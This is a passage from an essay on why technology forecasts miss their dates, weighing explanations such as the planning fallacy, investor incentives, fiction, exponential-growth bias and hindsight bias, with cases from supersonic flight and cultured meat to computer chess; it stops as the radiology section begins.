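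Computing also had a speed trend that stopped. Intel's processors went from 5 million cycles per second in 1978 to about 3 billion in 2002. Another 24 years at that rate would have brought them to nearly 2,000 billion by 2026, but the fastest desktop chips run at about 6 billion. Speeds stopped rising at the old rate because chips had become too hot. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to do more work in parallel, so the number of transistors was much better to forecast than the number of cycles per second.

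### Why the line stopped

Physics explains why speed got expensive, but not why people stopped paying for it or why so many other things promised in the 1960s failed to appear. There are several competing explanations.

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer, blames regulation and a retreat from abundant energy in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He points out that American energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s after a long period of growth, and that the science fiction predictions that needed the most energy fared worst. He also argues that lawsuits and rules crippled the makers of small planes. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 such planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994.

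Small planes are Hall's best case, and a change in the law provided a partial test of it. In 1994 Congress limited lawsuits over older aircraft, and production recovered, but only to a fraction of its former level. So liability probably mattered, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. The energy argument is weaker, because low energy use could be a result of the slowdown rather than its cause, since people without flying cars don't buy fuel for them. Hall's theory also doesn't fit other countries well. France built enough reactors to get around 70% of its electricity from them, but has no more flying cars than other countries. The Soviet Union, where lawsuits couldn't hold up an airplane, stopped carrying passengers in its supersonic airliner after 55 flights.

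Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the period before 1970 was the exception. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that some improvements can happen only once, such as a city getting clean running water or travel going from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet. By his figures, American productivity (output after allowing for labor and capital) grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and about a third as fast from 1970 to 2014.

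Gordon's argument works well for air travel because each increase in speed saves less time than the last. Jets cut the Atlantic crossing from days by ocean liner to about seven hours, but Concorde saved only another three and a half. However, anyone can list one-time inventions in hindsight. In 1900, someone could have argued that the step from horse to train could not be repeated, and the Wright brothers flew three years later. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and a colleague of Gordon's, objects that better scientific instruments keep creating possibilities that nobody can list in advance.

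The anthropologist David Graeber argues in *Of Flying Cars and the Declining Rate of Profit* (2012) that the cause was political. He claims that governments and companies moved money from technologies that might have transformed society to ones that helped them control workers and information. He adds that scientists now spend so much time on grant applications and paperwork that they have little left for strange ideas.

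Funding explains some of what happened in space. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4% in 1966 to less than 1% a decade later. Graeber's theory is much harder to apply to airliners, because airlines compete for passengers and would have gained from faster planes if enough people had been willing to pay for them. Bureaucracy doesn't explain the contrast with computing either, because the Pentagon funded much of the early research on computers and the internet. Graeber could answer that computers are useful for control, but then almost any pattern of progress would fit his theory.

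Nicholas Bloom and three other economists make the case with the most data behind it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divide the growth of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They estimate that growth per researcher across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

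Critics question the measure because it expresses progress as a percentage, so a researcher who adds the same absolute improvement every year appears to get less productive. It also misses improvements in anything other than what it tracks. Airliners became far safer, quieter and more economical without getting faster, and if progress is measured by speed, all the work behind those improvements looks wasted.

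Even so, the chip result changes how we should explain Moore's law. Chips improved steadily because companies kept increasing their spending enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. They could afford to because each new generation of chips found more buyers. Faster air travel had no such growing market. This seems the most convincing account of why airliners and chips progressed so differently, although Hall's explanation still fits small planes and Graeber's still fits some of the Moon program.

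### What a forecaster could have known in 1969

People had good reason to expect supersonic travel. Soviet and European prototypes had both flown by March 1969, so the technology was much further along than the hoverboard. Nobody could have been expected to foresee that oil prices would quadruple in 1973 and 1974, and few economists predicted the productivity slowdown.

There were warnings, however. Airliners had not become faster for eleven years. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration had subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months, and about a quarter of the people surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. On the evidence of the time, a careful forecaster might reasonably have given supersonic airliners an even chance of being in common use by 2000, but not a 95% chance. Progress then slowed, and they did not come into common use.

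Holidays on the Moon differ because the trend behind them was in speed, not cost. Apollo sent nine crews of three to the Moon for about $25 billion, or nearly a billion dollars a seat. At Wright's rate, a 20% fall in cost with each doubling of output, reaching a million dollars a seat would take 31 doublings, or about two billion times as many seats. Much of the $25 billion went on development that nobody would have to repeat, but even from a starting price of $100 million a seat, reaching a million dollars would take more than 1.5 million times as many seats. Wright published his law in 1936, so Pan Am could have done this calculation before it opened the waiting list.

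## Why forecasters name dates that are too early

Pan Am had little reason to do that calculation, because the waiting list was good publicity whether or not anyone flew to the Moon. But the experts who answered RAND's questions in 1964 had nothing to sell, and about two-thirds of the events they forecast had not happened half a century later. Self-interest therefore can't explain every early date. Some explanations apply only to people building or selling a technology, while others apply to anyone who has to name a year.

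### Planning one's own project

People commit the *planning fallacy* when they believe that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, blame it on the internal approach, in which a planner thinks through the steps and difficulties of the particular project. In the external approach, the planner ignores the steps and considers how long such projects usually take. They add that people often underestimate the time needed even when they are penalized for it.

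Large construction projects are a poor test of this idea because builders may name an early date on purpose to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied students instead. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honors thesis course at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student gave a best guess of when they would submit, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded when the theses came in.

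| Assumption | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average. That figure is too low because it leaves out four students who hadn't finished when the records stopped two semesters later. The gap between the worst-case prediction and the actual time is small enough to be chance, but half of the students took longer than they had predicted for the worst case, so those predictions were too optimistic.

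Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. A supervisor could therefore have used the predictions to rank the students by when they would finish, but not to plan around the dates themselves.

In a second study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check their accuracy. This made no difference, which suggests that the students weren't just saying what they hoped or trying to impress the interviewer. On average, the students were 74% sure that they would finish a piece of academic work by the time they predicted, but 37% of them did. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites similar findings for personal tasks and paid work.

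The evidence about the cause is weaker. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about plans, 7% about past experience and 3% about what might go wrong. That fits the internal approach, but the students who mentioned the past were no more accurate than the others. In another experiment, reminding students of past assignments had no effect. The bias disappeared only when students also had to work out how the past might repeat this time. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate on average, because they guessed too late as often as too early.

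Arx Pax, the hoverboard company that rated its risk of failure at zero, fits the theory well. Working as a team may have added to its founders' optimism. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes later studies by Buehler and others in which business students were even more optimistic in groups than alone.

However, the theory doesn't cover people who forecast someone else's work. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when a student from an earlier experiment would finish a computer assignment. The students doing the assignment expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, overestimating by slightly more than the students had underestimated. Even observers who saw the student's plans but nothing about past performance predicted 8 days. If this result carried over to technology, a journalist writing about flying cars in 1957 should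 have been too pessimistic. It may not carry over, because the observers relied heavily on the assignments' deadlines, and flying cars had no deadline.

The difference in the size of the errors is also a problem for this explanation. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. A ten-year technology forecast that was off by the same ratio would be six years late, but the family flying car promised for 1967 is almost sixty years late.

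### Products that need several things at once

Suppose a product needs four components, and each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2030. If their arrival dates are independent, the chance that all four are ready by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as one new battery, they will all be ready or all be late, and the chance stays at 50%. Real projects are usually in between. For example, if the arrival dates follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 20%.

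A product is ready only when its last component is. Suppose it needs four components, and the dates they become ready are independent, each following a bell curve centered on 2030 with a standard deviation of five years. The product has an even chance of being ready when each component has an 84% chance, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Each component reaches 84% one standard deviation after 2030, in 2035. With ten components, the product doesn't have an even chance until the middle of 2037. A forecaster can therefore be right on average about every component and still name a date for the product that is years too early.

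Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that will be finished on time only if there are no strikes, no late deliveries and no unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but at least one of them may well occur. They cite the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel for the claim that intuition doesn't properly account for this. In one of her experiments, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷) and the single draw had a 50% chance. This is good evidence that people overestimate the chance that every step will succeed, but it gives little idea of how much the error matters. The bettors reduced their chance of winning by only two percentage points, and they knew the odds of every draw,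 whereas nobody knows the odds of each step in developing a new technology.

Insiders and outsiders can both make this mistake. They could make it today about Dubai's air taxi service, which has landing sites but still needs aircraft and approvals.

The opposite happens when a technology needs only one of several approaches to work. Video calling, for example, spread over the internet after the Picturephone had failed. If four independent approaches each have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2030, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. People tend to underestimate such combined chances, so they would be expected to name dates that are too late. Neglecting how probabilities combine can therefore make forecasts too early or too late, depending on the technology.

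Forecasters can also overcorrect. Almost any project can be split into twenty steps, and a forecaster who gives each step a 90% chance will conclude that the project has only a 12% chance of success. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. A company that has solved nineteen hard problems is probably good at solving problems, so its chance of solving the twentieth may be well above 90%.

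### What buyers will pay

AT&T put a working Picturephone on sale in 1970, so neither a missing component nor a delayed project explains its failure. Schnaars found in a survey that only about 20% of technology forecasts were accurate. In *Megamistakes*, he argues that failures like the Picturephone's happen because forecasters fall for the technology and forget to ask what buyers will get from it and how much they will pay.

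The Picturephone strongly supports his argument, because AT&T charged a high price for adding a picture to calls people could already make. The Aerocar also failed for lack of customers. In both cases, a forecaster who compared the price with that of the nearest alternative would have had good reason to doubt the projected sales.

But this explanation was made after the products had failed. Almost any failed product cost more than people were willing to pay, so the explanation fits nearly every commercial failure and is hard to refute. To test it properly, someone would have to rate products on price and usefulness before they went on sale, then check whether the ratings predicted which forecasts failed.

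Forecasters who think about buyers can still be wrong. Those who badly underestimated mobile phone use in the 1980s had thought about buyers but treated the price as fixed. Forecasters tend to overestimate use when they ignore the price and underestimate it when they assume that today's price will last.

Schnaars's explanation also can't account for inventions that everybody wants. RAND's experts wrongly predicted general immunization by 2000, but their mistake wasn't about the demand for it.

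### Promises that raise money

The *sociology of expectations* treats forecasts as actions with a purpose, as well as descriptions of the future. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe this as looking *at* the future instead of *into* it. They draw on Harro van Lente, who describes a technological promise as a kind of tacit contract. A researcher or company attracts attention, money and staff by promising a result. Those who provided these then expect the result, so the promise becomes an obligation. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is an editorial for a journal issue on the subject.

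An early date makes a company worth much more to investors. An investor who wants a return of 30% a year would pay about $270 million today for $1 billion due in five years, but less than $20 million for $1 billion due in fifteen. A founder who expects to need fifteen years has a strong reason to say five, or to give no date.

The published dates could be too early even if no founder exaggerated. An investor might choose among five teams whose estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of five years. If the investor backs the team with the earliest date, and the public hears only from that team, the published date will be almost six years too early on average.

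Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells instead of slaughtering animals, is a good test because we have a count of the predictions made about it. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) collects 273 public predictions, most of them by companies. By January 2022, the dates had passed for 90 predictions about when the meat would be on the market. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale.

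Even ten correct predictions is a generous count. Dullaghan lists nine of them. Three gave only a minimum number of years until the product would arrive. Another was Eat Just's announcement, in December 2020, that it would start selling a chicken nugget that week. A fifth was that a "commercially viable" product was achievable within seven years, but Eat Just sold its nuggets at a loss. The remaining four count as correct only because of those nuggets, which one private members' club in Singapore served at S$23 for two dishes. Dullaghan's volunteers tried to buy some and failed.

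However, the grading makes the 80 failures look slightly worse than they were. Someone who says "within five years" can be wrong only by being too early. Predictions with early dates also come due first, so correct predictions of a late arrival had not yet been graded. Including them probably wouldn't make the record good, because only 18 of the 113 market predictions still open in late 2021 looked more than five years ahead. Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher, suggested in reply to Dullaghan that pessimists are also missing because they think the technology is impossible or too uncertain to date, so they don't publish a date.

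Nuclear fusion, which would generate power by joining light atoms, has a similar reputation. The table compares what three cultured meat companies and three fusion developers promised with what happened. The fusion promises are a few prominent examples, not a systematic count.

| Company and date | Promise or target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Just (now Eat Just), February 2018 | Meat on shelves by the end of 2018 | Nuggets at one club in December 2020 |
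| Memphis Meats (now Upside Foods), March 2018 | Expensive restaurants by 2019 | One San Francisco restaurant in July 2023 |
| Aleph Farms, December 2018 | Steak ready to sell within two years | Israeli approval in January 2024 |
| Lockheed Martin, October 2014 | Prototype fusion reactor within five years | No such prototype by 2019 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021 | More energy out of the fuel than goes in by 2025 | Company postponed the machine's start to 2027 |
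| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity from fusion in 2024 | Machine started up in December 2024 |

Aleph Farms made one wrong prediction and one right one in the same month. It expected to have a steak ready within two years, but it also said that its product would not be on sale for at least two years. Dullaghan's list of correct predictions includes the second statement.

Cultured meat has remained scarce since then. The chicken product that Eat Just put in a Singapore butcher's shop in 2024 was only 3% cultured meat. Florida banned the sale of cultured meat that year and Texas followed in 2025, and progress in the laboratory could not have prevented either ban.

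Helion's date shows how closely a company's promises can be tied to its funding. In 2021 investors gave Helion $500 million and committed another $1.7 billion if it reached certain milestones. In 2023, before it had produced any net electricity, the company agreed to supply Microsoft from a fusion plant due to start in 2028, which is the sort of obligation that van Lente describes.

All this fits the incentive theory, but the planning fallacy predicts the same early dates from the same companies. We could tell the two explanations apart if we could see the companies' private schedules. Private dates later than the public ones would suggest salesmanship, while matching dates would suggest sincere optimism. A former cultured meat scientist, in the discussion of Dullaghan's results, blamed technical problems that were much harder than most people knew "or would care to admit", which is consistent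 with both explanations.

People with nothing to sell made similar mistakes about cultured meat. One participant in the discussion admitted losing a bet that it would be in grocery stores by then, and a bettor gains nothing from a date that is too early. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the price of products with at least 20% cultured meat to fall to $3 per 100 grams or less between 2022 and 2027. Most of that period has passed, and the 2024 product in Singapore contained far less than 20% cultured meat.

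Skeptics may have made the opposite error, like the observers in the assignment experiment. Rethink Priorities, where Dullaghan worked, predicted in *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022) that cultured meat would remain a small industry. According to *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, two independent evaluators think this was probably too pessimistic, partly because the panel was small and a units error lowered the estimates.

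The fusion project ITER, an experimental reactor that 33 countries are building in France, fits only a broad version of the incentive theory. In 2006 the partners planned to start it up in 2016, and in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034. ITER has no shares to sell, but it needs governments to keep paying. Motorola is harder to explain, because it had every reason to talk up the mobile phone in 1980, yet its own projection for 2000 was far too low.

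Brown and Michael found in their study of animal-to-human transplants that failed expectations damage the reputation of a whole field, so people inside it sometimes need to tone down the rhetoric. This is one reason why companies don't all promise their products almost immediately. The restraint should be weakest where companies receive money long before the promised date.

### Breakthroughs within a lifetime

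Some early dates may come from hope rather than salesmanship. The *Maes-Garreau law* is the claim that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive at about the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy them. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

The original evidence is anecdotal. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into a computer and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. Kelly heard this from Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

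Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on predictions of AI that would match human abilities. They had 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only twelve of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, compared with about 18% expected by chance if the dates were scattered evenly over the thirty years on either side of death. If the law were true, older people should also expect AI much sooner than younger people do, because they have less time left. AI Impacts checked this in a later version of the same data and found a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero.

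This is fairly strong evidence that the law doesn't hold for human-level AI, but weaker evidence against wishful thinking in general. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind might save the predictor from death, while human-level AI wouldn't do so directly. The law could still hold for mind copying, but we can't tell without Maes's data.

Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for a different pattern, in which AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* quotes, calls twenty years "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". A date that far ahead is close enough to make the work seem important, but too far off to embarrass the predictor soon.

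The paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. The lifetime test didn't use that column, so the mistake doesn't affect it. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. He found that 54% of predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Self-interest could explain the difference, but so could selection, since people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

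A habit of always saying "twenty years" would produce some dates that are too late as well as some that are too early. Suppose someone predicts every year from 2000 onwards that a technology is twenty years away, and it arrives in 2060. The forecasts made before 2040 are too early, the 2040 forecast is exactly right, and the nineteen after it are too late.

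## Why audiences misjudge the pace of change

None of these explanations covers the hoverboard, because no forecaster promised one for 2015. People who felt that year that it was overdue got the idea from seeing a picture of one. Psychologists have studied how audiences form such expectations and later misremember them, and the errors they found don't all skew judgment in the same direction.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

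*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election, which had not yet taken place. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in their predictions of the team's record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event they had imagined, but explaining it had no additional effect on their predictions.

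Carroll attributes the effect to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The season-record result suggests that the effect is unreliable, since a good season should have meant more wins as well as a bowl game. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues extended the finding to personal events. People who imagined being arrested or winning a contest thought it more likely to happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later.

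These experiments measured likelihood rather than dates, but a higher likelihood by a given year implies an earlier expected date. Suppose someone in 1989 thinks hoverboards have the same small chance of arriving each year, and a 10% chance of arriving by 2015. That implies a 50% chance that they arrive within about 170 years. If the film raises the 10% to 20%, the time needed for a 50% chance falls to about 80 years.

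It is unclear whether films have this effect. A film supplies a far more detailed picture than most people would imagine on their own, which could strengthen the effect. But viewers know the picture is invented, while Carroll's students were imagining things that might well happen within months. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to watch *Back to the Future Part II* or a film set in the present, then asking both groups when they expect a hoverboard to go on sale. They should ask again a month later, because a brief effect wouldn't matter much.

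### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that a story can distort people's thinking even if nobody believes it. Storytellers have to choose one future and fill it with detail. They can't write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. The future they choose also has to be entertaining. He quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that films about humanity suddenly going extinct are rare because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

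He argues that asking "Will we have hoverboards?" singles out one possibility from a huge number before anyone estimates a probability. We can measure the evidence needed to do this in *bits*, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If there were 1,024 equally plausible ways for teenagers to get around in 2015, singling out one would take ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The film singles out the hoverboard without that evidence. Someone who then gives it a 20% chance may feel cautious, but that is about 200 times the 1-in-1,024 chance it started with.

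The hoverboard fits this account well. Arx Pax and Lexus spent years and a good deal of money imitating one prop, while teenagers got a two-wheeled scooter that hardly anyone had been waiting for. The parents who called the effects company in 1989 are a different case, because they believed the director's joke rather than generalizing from a story. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that audiences take films literally, and he points out that people who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war.

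Holograms are an even better example. In the film, a shark made of light lunges out of a cinema and closes its jaws on Marty. A real hologram is a plate or film that records the pattern of light coming from an object, and a viewer sees the image only by looking toward that surface. For the shark to appear in open air, mist, moving particles or some other material would have to scatter its light to Marty's eyes. Laboratories have drawn small images in the air with moving particles, but nothing like the shark. Yet holograms have been in common use for decades. Mastercard began putting them on its cards in 1983 to make forgery harder. People who complained in 2015 that holograms had never arrived probably had one in their wallet, but they didn't count it because they took the word to mean the fictional kind.

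Yudkowsky recalls a discussion of whether links between brains and computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was arguing about a person who didn't exist.

His examples are more convincing than his evidence. He cites no experiment on films and relies partly on research into priming, which claimed that glimpsing a single word could strongly affect people's judgments. Several well-known priming results have since failed to replicate. He also accepts that a story can be weak evidence of what its author expects, which seems right. We can learn something about what technologists thought in 1999 from the computers in *Minority Report*, though we would have learned more by asking the technologists.

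### What the camera can show

A viewer understands the hoverboard in about two seconds, because a boy is standing on a skateboard with no wheels. A computer network is much harder to film, because a character usually has to explain its effects, such as messages arriving sooner and shops closing. Films about the future therefore contain more vehicles than a balanced list of coming inventions would.

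Spielberg chose familiar gloves and phones for *Minority Report* against his designers' advice, which is direct evidence of this pressure. But ease of filming doesn't explain everything filmmakers leave out. It would have been easy to show Marty with a phone in his pocket, but nobody thought of it.

Forecasts about computers and communications have a much better record than forecasts about vehicles. An audience that mainly remembers the vehicle forecasts will therefore remember mostly disappointments, even if the forecasts made at the time were, as a whole, no worse than usual.

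### Growth that people underestimate

People badly underestimate exponential growth even without the influence of films. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a made-up pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, with each value about 2.72 times the one before. They asked for an intuitive estimate for 1979, when the same growth would give about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

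A follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes a simple model that fits such answers. If the true growth factor is e^b, people continue the series as if it were αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person would extend the pollution index from 148 to about 400 instead of 22,000. They would also treat ten doublings as two, expecting something to become 4 times as large instead of 1,024 times. Showing people more of the series doesn't improve their estimates.

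In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers cite it more and more. At least one of the study's famous figures sounds worse than it is. Someone who continued the series with a yearly factor of 2.37 instead of 2.72 would have the factor only 13% too low, but would get half the target after five years. The other figure is harder to excuse, because a participant who reached only a tenth of the target had to use a factor of about 1.7, which is lower than any yearly increase in the series.

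The target also depends on the growth continuing. A participant who expected pollution to level off, or a government to step in, may have understood the arithmetic. Someone who predicted in 1969 that travel speeds would stop climbing would have been right.

Later experiments leave little doubt that the bias exists. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends on scatterplots by pointing or naming a number. Participants were accurate and largely unbiased with straight lines, but underestimated exponential curves when the points were noisy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people greatly underestimated the growth of an epidemic even though they were living through one. The cause is less settled, and *The exponential growth bias in graphs* describes recent findings about it as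 conflicting.

The size of the error depends heavily on how the growth is presented. According to *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), the error is much smaller when people hear a doubling time instead of a growth rate. In the epidemic experiment, it was smaller on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people also do considerably better with a falling series than a rising one, though only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers matched the statistical norm. If these results carry over to technology, an audience should understand "the price of a transistor halves every year and a half" better than "the number of transistors per dollar grows by 59% a year", which describes the same trend.

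### How people remember their own predictions

Audiences could correct all these errors over time if they remembered what they had expected. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested whether people do, using students in three classes at two Israeli universities. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students gave a probability for each of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their original probabilities and to reconstruct any they couldn't remember. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

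For outcomes they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after longer gaps. Based on the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an outcome a 50% chance would typically remember giving it about 73% if it had happened and 39% if it hadn't.

As a result, the past looked much less surprising than it had been. The students reported that 10% of the outcomes they had originally given no chance had happened. But very few of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people who forget their surprises miss the evidence they need to forecast better.

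Later studies have continued to find this *hindsight bias*, although it is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies in 1991 and found a small average effect.

In the original experiment, only 57% of the students lowered their remembered probabilities for outcomes that hadn't happened, which could easily be chance. In one class the majority raised them. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may hardly notice when something fails to happen. So we shouldn't be quick to assume that everyone who laughed at the hoverboard in 2015 had forgotten believing in it. The bias should be stronger for the film's video call, which did come true. People who use video calls every day will tend to think anyone could have predicted them, so a forecaster who was right about them gets little credit.

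### Which predictions people repeat

People usually overlook things that don't happen, but the film gave an exact date for the hoverboard, so newspapers had a reason to report on October 21, 2015 that none had arrived. Most forecasts have no such date. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted in 1967 that businesses would use computers for almost everything, but that story wouldn't have been funny, and no particular day gave editors a reason to run it.

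People can badly distort the record by repeating failed predictions more often than successful ones. Suppose that forecasters make 100 predictions and get half of them right. If people retell one in five of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes, a later reader will come across ten failures and one success, and will conclude that forecasters are right about 9% of the time instead of 50%. The graded collections are useful because they include the dull predictions. Their scores vary widely, but even the lowest, Schnaars's 20%, is higher than a list of failures like flying cars would suggest.

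People also joke about forecasts that were far too low, such as the one of 900,000 American mobile phone users. They repeat striking successes too, such as Asimov's prediction that people would read books on their telephone screens. They seem to retell extreme cases of every kind more often than ordinary forecasts that came true roughly on time. Readers will therefore conclude that forecasters are dreamers if they read only about flying cars, or that they lack imagination if they read only about mobile phones.

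### Too near and too far

Vivid pictures should make audiences expect a technology too early, and poor intuition for exponential growth should make them expect it too late. Which error is larger will depend on the technology. Only the first applies to the hoverboard, which is easy to picture but had no steady fall in cost. Only the second applies to solar power, because panels are dull to look at and their price fell steadily for decades. Both apply to video calls, and we can't tell from Carroll's experiments or the extrapolation studies which is larger.

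Poor intuition for exponential growth can by itself lead people to overestimate early change and underestimate later change. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the total number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and participants underestimated growth over the whole period by 45.7% on average. This pattern matches Amara's law, but hope or hype about the future can't explain it, because participants were estimating days that had already passed.

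The claim that people overestimate progress is therefore too simple. It may be true of flying machines and of the first few years of a product that later succeeds, but people did not overestimate mobile phones in the 1980s. Sorting technologies by vividness and cost trend is also open to hindsight bias, because anyone who does it today already knows how hoverboards and solar panels turned out. A fair test would use technologies that are still in development. One group would rate how easy each one is to picture and how steadily its cost is falling, and a second group would say when it expects each one to arrive. The researchers would then wait for those dates to pass.

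## AI forecasts whose dates have passed: chess, radiology and driverless cars

The most famous artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts whose dates have passed concern chess, radiology and driverless cars. They are famous largely because they failed, so they can't show how often AI forecasts fail in general, but it is fairly clear why each one failed.

### A chess champion within ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He published the forecast in 1958 in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, written with Allen Newell, who had helped him build one of the first AI programs.

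Ten years later the best program, MIT's Mac Hack, played like an ordinary club member. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet AI researchers that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, about 29 years later than forecast.

Readers of the forecast wanted to know whether a program could beat the champion, and in 1967 none could have done so under any rules. A very literal grader could still argue that the exception about the rules keeps the forecast from being wrong, because only people can compete for the title. For that reason, and because the title wasn't at stake in its match, Deep Blue didn't strictly become champion either.

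The forecast looks especially bold given the machines of the time. In 1957 Alex Bernstein of IBM finished one of the first programs that could play a full game of chess. It took about eight minutes to choose a move and compared about 2,400 positions, or five per second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million per second, a 40-million-fold increase that amounts to about 25 doublings. Those doublings took engineers forty years, an average of 19 months each. To achieve them in ten years, engineers would have needed to double the speed every five months.

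Simon and Newell expected chess programs to use heuristics as well as speed. Heuristics are the rules of thumb that let a good player ignore nearly all the legal moves. The idea was reasonable. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. But programmers took decades to find heuristics that good, and in 1957 Simon and Newell had no trend from which to estimate how long it would take.

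Computers were getting faster at a steady rate, and by the 1980s chess programs were improving steadily too. Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in chess strength and predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. He was right, but he made so many predictions that one success is weak evidence of good judgment. It is better evidence that extending a trend works, because he had a steady trend to extend, unlike Simon and Newell.

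They made three other ten-year forecasts in the same paper. One was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, this forecast was almost exactly as late as the chess one. The other two, about music that critics would value and the form of theories in psychology, are too vague to date.

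### Hinton's advice to radiologists

*Capability* is what a system can do when tested, and *deployment* is its use in ordinary work or life outside tests and trials. The distinction matters because a chess program can win a match without customers or a license, but medical software needs both to be deployed.

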